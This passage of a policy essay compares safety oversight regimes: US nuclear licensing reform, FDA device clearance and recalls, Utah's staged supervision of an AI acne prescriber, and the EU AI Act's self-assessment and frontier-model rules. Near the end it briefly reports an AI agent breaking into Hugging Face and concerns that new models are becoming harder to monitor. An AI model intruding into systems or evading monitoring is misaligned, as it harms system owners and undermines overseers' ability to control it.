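Many of these reforms have support in both parties, and an independent regulator might well have adopted them, but the NRC's independence is now in doubt. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Hanson, who was still a commissioner, without giving a specific reason. About a year later the Supreme Court gave the president sweeping power to remove NRC commissioners, according to *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* (2026) by Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Pallone warned that Democrats would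 stop supporting nuclear bills if Trump dismissed or threatened another commissioner.

Fixed terms were supposed to let commissioners refuse an application without fear of losing their jobs. A commissioner who can be fired at any time has a reason to avoid unpopular refusals, even if the White House never mentions a particular reactor.

The staff are under strain too. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the NRC was losing its "very senior, most experienced folks" and replacing them with interns and fellows. The White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut nearly 200 more full-time staff. In November the NRC narrowed the role of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. The new route requires the agency to find mistakes in another department's analysis, and all of this makes it less able to do so.

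### The nuclear title of the 2026 permitting Act

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act speeds up some of the NRC's work, but the commission still makes the decisions. According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement in Support of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act*, the act's nuclear title and a section on the Energy Department together draw on four House bills.

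The NRC no longer has to hold a hearing on certain licence applications if nobody affected asks for one. This is the least controversial change, since the staff and commissioners still review the application. The NRC may also pay some career staff more, which could slow the loss of experts. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026), the Act sets deadlines of 90 to 120 days for other agencies' decisions after an environmental review, but exempts nuclear authorisations.

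Companies may now start building uranium enrichment plants, which make reactor fuel, before they have a licence. Supporters say this could save more than a year, according to *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures* (Keith, 2026). The company bears the financial risk if the NRC refuses the licence. But officials may find it harder to refuse once a plant is half built, just as TÜV SÜD's engineers found it hard to refuse a certificate when that would have halted Vale's mine.

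The Energy Department section responds to the secret rewriting of the rules. As introduced by Representative Kathy Castor, the underlying bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Department of Energy Nuclear Transparency Act* (2026), would require the department to announce any change to a safety directive within 24 hours. The department would also have to publish its safety analyses, minus commercially sensitive information, and each authorisation for a facility in Hazard Categories 1 to 3. The public would learn of changes quickly but would have no right to comment before the department made them.

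### The case for the lighter route and the objections

Supporters argue first that small reactors can do less damage. A reactor producing 1 megawatt of electricity builds up roughly a thousandth as much short-lived radioactive material as a 1,000-megawatt plant. Nick Touran, a nuclear consultant, says this rules out an accident like Chernobyl or Fukushima. Many of the new designs also have passive safety features, which use gravity, natural circulation and the behaviour of the fuel to shut down and cool the reactor without pumps or quick action by operators.

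Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, replies that a small reactor can still leak radiation. Companies want to put these reactors closer to towns, perhaps without emergency plans for the surrounding area, which would offset part of the benefit of their size. Several designs also use uranium enriched to higher levels, which could attract thieves. The history of small reactors supports both sides. In 1961, SL-1, a 3-megawatt Army reactor in Idaho, exploded and killed its three operators, but the accident did little harm beyond the remote site. The Atomic Energy Commission, the Energy Department's predecessor, was responsible for the reactor's safety.

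Supporters also say that developers need real experience. Isaiah Taylor, Valar's founder, argues that the NRC "is not built for R&D" and that engineers learn by turning reactors on. The Energy Department has decades of experience with experimental reactors. These are strong reasons to let the department authorise prototypes, but they don't explain the July 4 deadline. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, objects that nobody can say in advance how long a review of a new design will take.

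The argument that the NRC was too cautious depends partly on the science of low radiation doses. Trump's order rejected the usual model, which assumes that any dose carries a risk proportional to its size. Data on very low doses are too uncertain to show whether the model is correct. The NRC considered abandoning it but decided in 2021 to keep it. Excessive caution is also harmful, because the coal and gas power stations used in place of nuclear ones harm people. But if licensing is only one cause of the delays, faster approval will produce fewer new plants than its supporters hope. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that sceptics doubt whether advanced reactors will be affordable.

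Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the NRC under President Obama, is more worried about what comes after the pilot. She says that the NRC may consider the department's findings but must do its own analysis, because companies could build dozens or hundreds of reactors from the same design. This is the most important objection. A light review is easy to defend for a zero-power test in the Idaho desert, where the possible harm is small. A commercial fleet has more radioactive material and more neighbours, and any design flaw would be repeated in every unit, as happened with the 737 MAX. The NRC responds that applicants must account for every difference between the test reactor and the commercial plant and must still meet all its requirements.

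The Clean Air Task Force (2026), an environmental group that wants more reactors, told the Senate that losing public trust would damage bipartisan support for faster deployment. Hanson made the same point about the secret rules.

Too few of the new reactors have run to judge the pilot by its safety record. The NRC's benchmark for commercial plants is less than one damaged core in 10,000 years of reactor operation. Even if the new reactors were a hundred times worse, with a 1 in 100 chance of serious damage each year, four of them would have about a 96 percent chance of running for a full year without an accident. To show with 95 percent confidence that a design meets the benchmark, operators would need about 30,000 accident-free reactor-years, so regulators have to rely on analysis and testing instead.

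## Medical devices cleared by comparison with older ones

The NRC's new rule lets a reactor company rely on an earlier authorisation if it accounts for every difference. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has handled most medical devices on a similar principle since 1976, and its record shows what can happen to a product line when each version only has to resemble an earlier one.

### Clearance and approval

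The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Bandages are in Class I, powered wheelchairs in Class II and pacemakers in Class III. Most Class I devices are exempt from review. A Class III device normally needs premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to prove, usually with clinical trials, that the device itself is safe and effective.

Most other devices that need review take a route known as 510(k), after a section of the federal drug and device law. According to FDA's *How to Find and Effectively Use Predicate Devices*, the manufacturer must prove "substantial equivalence" to a predicate, a device already legally on the US market that is not subject to premarket approval. The two devices must have the same intended use, and differences in technology must not raise new kinds of safety questions. The evidence is mostly laboratory testing. Although the official name is premarket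 notification, the company must wait for the FDA's decision, so the route is a fast track.

According to archived FDA guidance, a new kind of device automatically falls into Class III, the strictest class, unless the manufacturer can show that it is equivalent to an older device or the FDA reclassifies it. Under the recombinant DNA guidelines, by contrast, an experiment that fits no other category goes to the notice tier. The FDA's default also gives companies a strong reason to find a predicate.

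The fees below come from FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)*, the submission counts from FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)*, and the time for premarket approval from *Recall Rates of Total Knee Arthroplasty Devices*.

| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| What the company must show | Equivalence to a device already on sale | Safety and effectiveness of the device itself |
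| Clinical trial | Usually unnecessary | Usually necessary |
| Time for review | 90 days' notice before sale | Up to 180 days, and generally longer |
| Standard fee, fiscal 2027 | $28,653 | $636,732 |
| Submissions, fiscal 2025 | 4,151 | 581, including changes to approved devices |

Trials cost far more than the fees. In a 2010 industry-backed survey, companies estimated that bringing a device to market cost an average of about $31 million through 510(k) and $94 million through premarket approval.

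### The DePuy hip

DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, sold an artificial hip called the ASR XL in which a metal ball turned inside a metal cup. The FDA cleared it without a clinical trial. In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013), Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg used FDA files to trace its predicates, the older devices it was compared with, and the predicates of those predicates. The family tree went back more than five decades and contained 95 devices, including 52 different cup components.

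Nobody had to compare the ASR XL with the oldest device in its chain of predicates. If each generation were 5 percent larger than its predicate on some dimension, the fifteenth would be about twice as large as the original on that dimension, even though each comparison would look reasonable.

The ASR XL also combined features that no earlier device had combined: a porous surface for bone to grow into, metal moving against metal, and balls of 57 to 63 millimetres, larger than those of its predicates. Ardaugh and colleagues point out that the FDA still assessed these features by comparison with existing devices. A part that works well in one hip may fail in another, so it is hard to predict from evidence about each feature how the combination will perform. Boeing had relied on a similar comparison when it presented MCAS as an addition to an existing system.

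In many patients the metal surfaces shed particles that damaged the surrounding tissue. By 2010, according to the joint registry for England and Wales, surgeons had replaced or repaired about 13 percent of ASR XL hips within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy had withdrawn the device in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand", and recalled it worldwide in 2010. About 93,000 patients had received an ASR hip. In 2013 Johnson & Johnson agreed to pay about $2.5 billion to settle thousands of American claims.

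Two versions of DePuy's ASR hip took different routes, which allows a rare comparison. One replaced the head of the patient's thigh bone and reached the US market through the lighter route. The other used the same cup but capped the patient's own bone. It needed premarket approval, so DePuy had to submit clinical data, and in 2009 the FDA refused to approve it. In 2016 the FDA began to require premarket approval for metal-on-metal total hips too.

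Surgical meshes, like hip implants, can have long chains of predicates. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015 and found 771 links between devices and their predicates. Some chains could not be followed further because the public files did not identify the predicate, so outsiders cannot always check which older devices a clearance ultimately depends on.

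### Recalls under the two routes

Recalls are the best available measure of how often the FDA lets a bad device onto the market. The most serious grade, Class I, means a reasonable chance of serious injury or death. Confusingly, Class I devices are the least risky.

Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011) examined how the devices in the most serious recalls from 2005 to 2009 had reached the market. Of 113 recalls, 80 involved devices cleared through 510(k) and eight involved devices exempt from review, according to *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a systematic review by Kramer and colleagues. Thirteen of the 80 were Class III devices, which should normally have gone through premarket approval. The FDA still let some older types of high-risk device use 510(k), and it cleared 228 such devices between 2003 and 2007. Zuckerman and her colleagues suggested that premarket approval might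 have revealed some of the dangers sooner, although trials are often too small to catch a rare malfunction.

The share of recalls says nothing about how risky a typical cleared device is, because 510(k) devices vastly outnumber the others. From 2003 to 2007 the FDA cleared about 70 of them for every device that won an original premarket approval. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* corrects for this by following devices that reached the market from 2008 to 2017:

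| Chance of a recall within nine years | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Any recall | 12.6% | 32.0% |
| Class I recall | 0.9% | 5.8% |

More than 99 percent of cleared devices had no Class I recall in nine years, although cleared devices accounted for 97 percent of all recall events. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*, published in July 2026, found a lower rate of Class I recalls in that field. Manufacturers recalled 197 of the 3,194 devices cleared from 2008 to 2023, and 11 of those recalls were Class I.

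The higher recall rate among devices with premarket approval fits a system in which the FDA sends riskier devices, on average, down that stricter route. It doesn't show that approval makes devices more dangerous. Doctors also probably watch a new heart valve more closely than a new wound dressing, and a manufacturer has to notice a fault before it can recall a device. Most serious recalls still involve cleared devices because there are so many more of them.

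Abolishing the lighter route would also be expensive. At standard rates, charging all 4,151 applicants in 2025 the higher fee would cost them about $2.5 billion more a year, not counting the cost of trials. At a recall rate of 0.9 percent, about 37 of those devices would have a Class I recall within nine years. The extra fees alone would come to almost $70 million for each serious recall, and full review would prevent only some of them.

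An easier reform would target predicates that their makers have recalled, which the law still lets companies cite. Two articles in *JAMA* in January 2023 examined the consequences. Everhart and colleagues studied about 35,000 cleared devices and found that those relying on predicates under an ongoing recall were more likely to be recalled themselves. Kadakia and colleagues looked at devices with Class I recalls from 2017 to 2021. Where they could identify the predicates, 44 percent of the devices relied on one that had also had a Class I recall. Compared with matched predicates, recalled ones were 6.4 times as likely to lead to another device with a Class I recall. Some kinds of device, such as ventilators, are harder to build safely, which probably explains part of the association. Still, a regulator could easily treat a recalled predicate as a reason to ask for more evidence.

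### The proposal to replace 510(k)

The FDA had asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, to review the route. In July 2011 its committee concluded that 510(k) could not reliably establish safety, because it tests only for similarity to older devices and nobody had systematically assessed the original devices of 1976. The committee recommended replacing the route with a new system that combined review before sale with better monitoring afterwards. It thought the available data too poor to judge whether devices on the market were generally unsafe.

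Jeffrey Shuren, who ran the FDA's device centre, answered that the agency should keep the process but was open to other ideas for improving it. AdvaMed, the manufacturers' association, said the report did not deserve serious consideration and objected to replacing a working system with an untested one. Manufacturers mainly complained that reviews were too slow. *Medical Device Regulation*, a 2012 commentary in *PLoS Medicine*, took the opposite view of the same period, calling it concerning that 78 percent of the devices in the serious recalls had not been considered high risk.

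Congress kept the route. The committee was right that equivalence does not establish safety, but it had no figures showing that a replacement would prevent enough harm to justify the cost. The recall data published since then support fixing the chain of predicates rather than abolishing the route.

### AI devices and changes approved in advance

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled medical devices, most of which help doctors read scans, had 1,247 entries in July 2025. In 2023, when the list had 691 entries, about 97 percent had been cleared through the 510(k) route. That route does not require tests on patients before sale, so many AI devices reach hospitals with little or no clinical evaluation.

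*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) matched every AI device on the FDA's list to the agency's recall database in November 2024. Of 950 devices, 60 had a total of 182 recall events, most often because of wrong diagnoses or measurements. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of clearance. Recalls were concentrated among devices with no reported clinical validation and among those from publicly traded companies. These are only associations. Large companies probably sell more units, which gives users more chances to find a fault. The 6 percent recall rate is likely to grow because most of these devices were only a few years old.

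AI devices also change more often than hip implants. A manufacturer may want to retrain its software every few months on new scans, but a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new 510(k). In December 2022 Congress therefore let the FDA approve predetermined change control plans. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application, and once the FDA agrees, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new submission.

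A plan lists the intended changes, sets out how the company will develop and test each one, and assesses the risks. For instance, the maker of software that finds collapsed lungs on X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. It would commit to testing each version on a fixed set of images never used for training, and to releasing the version only if it finds at least as many collapsed lungs as before. If a version fails, or the company wants the software to look for tumours as well, the plan no longer applies.

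The company still runs the tests and reads the results, so it self-certifies each update within limits that the FDA has set. This is much safer than ordinary self-certification because the company must choose the test and the passing score before it knows how the new version performs. Congress also stopped the plans from lengthening the chain of predicates by allowing other companies to use as a predicate only the version that the FDA cleared, not one changed under the plan.

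The method depends on knowing in advance what will change and how to measure it. That is realistic for software with one task but much harder for a frontier model, whose next version may have abilities that nobody thought to test. The FRONTIER Act and other AI bills must account for this when they define a substantial modification.

### Utah's AI prescriber

Utah is trying another approach, relaxing supervision in stages as evidence accumulates. Its AI policy office and professional licensing division can agree not to enforce particular state rules against a company for a limited time. On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health, a New York company, began letting its AI prescribe acne treatments to adults in Utah under such an agreement.

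Patients photograph their faces and answer questions about their health. The software scores the acne and chooses among eight creams and gels, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). It must refer severe cases, pregnant patients and some others to a doctor, a rule the agreement calls a hard stop. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes the supervision:

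- For the first 100 patients, two physicians review every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy.
- For roughly the next 400, the AI sends prescriptions directly and physicians review all of them afterwards, once a week.
- After that, physicians check a sample of at least 10 percent each month.

To move up a stage, the AI must agree with the physicians at least 95 percent of the time and miss no hard stops. The company cannot set these benchmarks alone, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Any severe adverse event must be reported to the state within 24 hours, and physicians must then go back to reviewing every prescription.

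The state learned some of this from an earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions. The Utah Medical Licensing Board complained that nobody had consulted it and that the pilot put patients at risk. The state kept the pilot but removed two drugs. It also now requires 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines, rather than 250 in total, before relaxing supervision. Under the old rule, a company could qualify on easy cases and then use the lighter supervision for harder ones. Nolla met the board before its pilot began, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews.

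A monthly sample is good at detecting a general decline in an AI's agreement with doctors. Nolla says its AI agreed with doctors in more than 96 percent of internal tests, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*. Suppose it issues 1,000 prescriptions a month, physicians check 100, and the state investigates whenever they disagree with nine or more. If true agreement stays at 96 percent, this rule triggers an unnecessary investigation in about 2 percent of months. If agreement falls to 90 percent, it triggers an investigation in the first month about 68 percent of the time, and within two months about 90 percent.

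Reviewing a 10 percent sample is a poor way to detect rare, serious errors. Suppose that 1 prescription in 1,000 is dangerous, perhaps because the AI has treated a skin cancer as acne. Each dangerous prescription has a one in ten chance of being reviewed, so on average the AI will have issued ten by the time reviewers see one. Reviewers have a 35 percent chance of missing all of the first ten. The earlier stages don't help much either, because 500 prescriptions would include no dangerous ones about 61 percent of the time.

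The rule against missed hard stops is also weaker than it looks. If 5 percent of patients should trigger a hard stop, the first 500 cases contain only about 25 tests of the rule. An AI that missed 11 percent of hard stops would have about a 5 percent chance of passing all 25.

Even checking every case would miss some errors. Reviewers see the same photographs and answers as the AI, so they may make the same mistakes, and a bad reaction may appear weeks after the review. Agreement with reviewers is also an imperfect standard because doctors often disagree with each other. In early results from the Doctronic pilot, presented by Boyd, who directs the state's AI office, reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. This is reassuring about the AI's typical decisions, but it does not show whether the AI or the reviewers were right.

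John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, doubts that AI can meet the standard for practising medicine alone. Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the software could free dermatologists to treat melanoma. Both points are reasonable, and acne creams are a sensible place to start because most mistakes cause only temporary redness or peeling. The Utah Office of AI Policy says it is less willing to test a tool when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. By that standard, sampling after release would be a poor safeguard for an AI system whose first serious error could kill many people.

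## The EU AI Act: developers assessing their own systems

Under the European Union's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, companies mostly assess their own systems, whereas in Utah officials decide when an AI prescriber may work with less supervision. The Act applies to any company that sells AI in the EU, wherever it is based. It has one track for AI with sensitive uses, such as hiring and policing, and another for general-purpose models. On the first track, companies usually certify their own systems. On the second, developers of the most powerful models notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, and then manage the risks under a plan they write themselves.

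### Deciding what counts as high-risk

A system can be "high-risk" under the Act because it is a product that already needs an outside safety check, such as many medical devices, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk because it has a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

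The company that develops an AI system, called the provider, decides whether it is high-risk. The provider starts from the purpose it has specified for the system, according to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*. Contracts and promotional material also count, so a careless advertisement could accidentally make a system high-risk, as Open Legal Blog Archive (2026) warns.

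Some systems with a listed use still escape the label. The legal text, in the European Commission's *Article 6*, exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. To qualify, the system must be intended to do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human judgement;
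- do preparatory work for an assessment in one of the listed areas.

A system that profiles people, for instance by automatically evaluating their performance or reliability, never qualifies.

A provider that considers its system exempt must write down its assessment and register the system in an EU database before selling it. National authorities can ask for the assessment, but the provider doesn't have to wait for anyone to read it. The notice tier for recombinant DNA has the same weakness. The four conditions for exemption are also open to interpretation. A provider could argue that software that highlights passages in exam essays only prepares the teacher's grading, but a busy teacher may grade only the highlighted passages.

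The Commission had until February 2, 2026, to publish guidelines with practical examples, but by May it had published only a draft, the *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026).

### Internal control and notified bodies

Providers of most high-risk systems assess them through internal control, the procedure set out in Annex VI and reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. The provider first checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It then examines its own technical documentation to see whether the AI system meets the requirements on risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. It also checks that its development process matches the documentation. Finally, it signs a declaration of conformity. No one outside the provider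 sees the documentation unless an authority asks for it.

Under Annex VII, a notified body reviews the provider's quality system and documentation, and it can examine the training data and run its own tests. A notified body is an organisation that a member state has approved to assess products and has notified to the Commission. The provider normally chooses the notified body and pays it. Article 43 sets most of the rules on who does the assessment.

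| Kind of system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Listed use that the provider considers exempt | The provider, which records its reasons and registers the system |
| Listed use in any area except biometrics | The provider, through internal control |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied official standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Biometrics, without such standards | A notified body, or a public authority if the police, immigration or asylum services will use the system |
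| AI in a product that already needs an outside check | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body |

Only systems in one of the eight areas can therefore need an outside assessor. That area covers remote biometric identification, sorting people by biometric traits, and emotion recognition. Providers certify systems in the other seven areas themselves, including those for exam grading and visa screening.

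The official "harmonised standards" are supposed to turn the Act's general requirements into specifications that a company can test against, but they are late. Until they exist, or the Commission issues substitutes, biometric systems must go to a notified body. For the other seven areas, the delay weakens review, because providers have to certify their own systems against general requirements such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy.

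If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider specified in advance don't count as a substantial modification and need no new assessment. The FDA's change control plans are similar, but the FDA has to agree to the plan, whereas under internal control only the provider reviews it.

### The case for self-assessment and the PIP scandal

The Commission's argument for relying on providers remains in the Act's preamble. According to the European Commission's *Recital 125*, outside assessment of high-risk AI systems is important in principle because of their complexity and risks. The Act limits it "at least in an initial phase" because professional certifiers have experience in product safety, and the other high-risk uses involve different kinds of risk.

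This is a reasonable argument that qualified assessors are scarce, since a firm that inspects lifts may not know whether software ranks job applicants fairly, but it is not evidence that providers assess themselves well. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas once it has considered how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have the capacity. Notified bodies may not develop that capacity on their own, because few will employ specialists in recruitment or credit while no provider in those areas needs outside assessment.

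A notified body also performed poorly in the well-known case of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of silicone breast implants. For years PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Its notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection company separate from TÜV SÜD. Inspectors visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and PIP's staff hid the evidence beforehand. The inspectors did not test implants or check the purchase records, which could have shown that PIP was buying too little of the approved gel.

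The French regulator uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after reports of unusually frequent ruptures. By then at least 300,000 women had PIP implants. An EU scientific committee later confirmed that PIP implants ruptured more often than others, but found no convincing evidence of a higher cancer risk.

In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, although they had to act on signs that a device might not comply. A Paris appeal court nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021, though the company described itself as a victim of PIP's fraud. The EU's 2017 law on medical devices made unannounced audits compulsory, but Annex VII of the AI Act requires only periodic audits.

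The PIP case is weak evidence in favour of self-assessment, because a company willing to deceive inspectors would also have signed a false declaration. It shows that an assessor offers little protection against fraud if it relies on what the provider chooses to show. PIP also paid its assessor, as Vale did with its dam. An assessor of AI would need to test the system that customers actually use, preferably without warning.

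### The digital omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the digital omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act. Parliament and the member states' governments reached a provisional deal on May 7, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*. The resulting regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on July 27, six days before the rules for listed uses were due to start.

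Those rules now start on December 2, 2027, a delay of 16 months. Rules for AI in regulated products start on August 2, 2028, a year later than planned. The legislators blamed delays in finishing standards and setting up national authorities.

The delay also increases the number of systems that will never need an assessment. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the rules start, the Act covers it only if its design later changes significantly. Further units of the same type are also exempt on these terms. Providers therefore have a reason to sell a first version before December 2027 and avoid redesigning it. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not their design changes.

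The most disputed change to self-classification was the Commission's proposal to stop registering systems that providers had themselves exempted. The Commission called this a proportionate way to reduce the burden, according to a record of its answers published by the Council of the European Union. Parliament and the Council kept registration, which they called "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but shortened the entry. Providers must still give their name, the system's purpose and the condition they rely on for the exemption, according to the European Commission's *Annex VIII*. They no longer have to summarise their reasons or list the countries where the system is on sale.

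A researcher can therefore see that a company claims to do "preparatory" work, but not why it thinks so. But if two companies sell similar tools and only one registers its tool as exempt, an authority has a good reason to ask for the file. *Article 49* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives August 2, 2026, as the start of the registration duty, but the classification rules it depends on don't apply until December 2027, so the register is unlikely to contain much before then.

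Notified bodies are not fully ready either. For 18 months from July 27, 2026, bodies already approved under laws on products such as medical devices may assess the AI in those products, if their earlier approval covered certain requirements on independence and competence. They must apply for approval under the AI Act by January 28, 2028. This stopgap does not cover assessors of biometric systems.

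One part of the omnibus weakens the link between assessors and the providers whose systems they assess. If the Commission's AI Office supervises a system that needs an outside assessment, the Commission assigns the work to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf. The provider still pays, but the Commission can dismiss a body that does the job badly. This will apply to few systems, and one example is a biometric tool that a model developer builds on its own model.

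### Frontier models

The second track depends on how a developer trained a model rather than on how customers use it. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach that threshold in about 29 days. Systemic risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

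The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains that the deadline is early because developers plan and reserve computing power in advance. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer can argue in its notification that the model should be treated as an exception because it poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the argument insufficient, the model is still classified as posing systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model this way on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The developer may then ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it has new reasons.

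This is much stricter than the exemption for listed uses, where the provider's own conclusion is enough. Training compute, like the grams of plutonium the Energy Department uses, leaves little room for argument, but it is a cruder measure of danger. Better training methods can produce a more capable model with the same compute, and officials depend largely on the developer's own count.

Once a model has been classified, the rules become much more permissive. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, but the Act sets no numerical limit on the remaining risk. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. Companies that sign its safety chapter write a framework describing the risks they will assess, the level of risk they will accept and the safeguards they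 will use. They also send the AI Office a report on each model. The code calls for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions, such as when a developer has searched and cannot find a qualified one. The developer thus sets its own risk limit and judges whether its model is within it.

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the Act and demonstrate compliance in another way. According to the omnibus, the code has "limited legal effect". Developers can use it to show compliance, but the law does not presume that signatories comply, whereas it does presume this of companies that follow a harmonised standard.

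Developers of new models have had these duties since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand information and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. *Article 92* lets the AI Office test a model, with access to the source code if necessary, when the developer's information is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. The Office can appoint outside experts to do the testing. *Article 93* then lets the Commission request safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

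Despite these powers, a developer that has notified the Commission can launch its model without waiting for approval, so in practice this track combines notification with self-certification. Withdrawal can work for a model that runs on the developer's servers, but it comes too late if the developer has published the weights.

### A hiring tool on both tracks

If an American developer trains a frontier model with 5 × 10^25 operations, and a small firm in Lyon uses it to build a tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs, the two companies have separate duties.

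The American developer notifies the Commission, assesses the model for dangers such as help with biological weapons, writes its framework and releases the model. The developer doesn't have to test whether the model ranks applicants fairly in this particular tool.

The Lyon firm starts with its product's purpose. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that employment is one of the listed areas whose rules the omnibus postponed. Ranking people by predicted performance at work is profiling, so the firm can't claim an exemption. If the tool only converted CVs into a common format, the firm could probably call that a narrow procedural task, record its reasoning and register the tool as exempt.

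The firm assesses the ranking tool through internal control, without a notified body. It checks its own data, tests and instructions for human oversight, signs the declaration and registers the tool. The developer has much of the information the firm needs, so the omnibus requires a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and help that the developer will provide. Breaking this requirement can now lead to a fine. A small customer may still have little power to insist on details.

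The supervisor depends on who made the tool. A national authority would supervise the Lyon firm, but if the American developer sold the same tool itself, the AI Office would. If the firm later switched to a newer model, it might need a new assessment, depending on whether it had planned for the change and how much the change affected compliance. If the firm sells the tool before December 2, 2027, and never significantly changes the design, it may avoid assessment altogether.

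No outsider has to examine the model and the tool together before employers use them. This risk is defensible for hiring because rejected applicants can complain and an authority can order corrections, although many will never learn why they were rejected. That reasoning doesn't work for a model that could help someone cause mass casualties.

### The first months of enforcement

The European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and it held them with developers for a year before it could impose fines. It has also set up a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and channels for complaints and whistleblowers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

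In July 2026, just before the new powers took effect, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. The article also cites a parliamentary briefing showing that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point for enforcement, although the deadline was August 2025.

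The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were called "simple" but were more complex than that label suggested.

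According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, by November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent safety incidents, including how many there had been, how they affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Uuk also describes an open letter in which three research and advocacy groups, supported by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and others, urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers. The groups objected that the Act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to become able to check claims about compute and test results. Such checks would be a practical improvement even without a licensing system. The AI Office already has the legal power to run its own tests in some circumstances, so it could repeat a few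 of the most important evaluations and compare the results with the developer's.

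## China: national filing and provincial registration of AI services

In China, officials log in to a new chatbot and test it before the public may use it, though the written criteria for passing mostly concern forbidden content. A company with its own model has to file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. A company that builds an application on a model somebody else has filed can use a shorter registration with the local CAC office.

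### Who has to file

Seven agencies led by the CAC issued the *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, or Interim Measures for generative AI services, in July 2023. The measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They don't apply to research or internal tools that the public cannot use, however capable the model.

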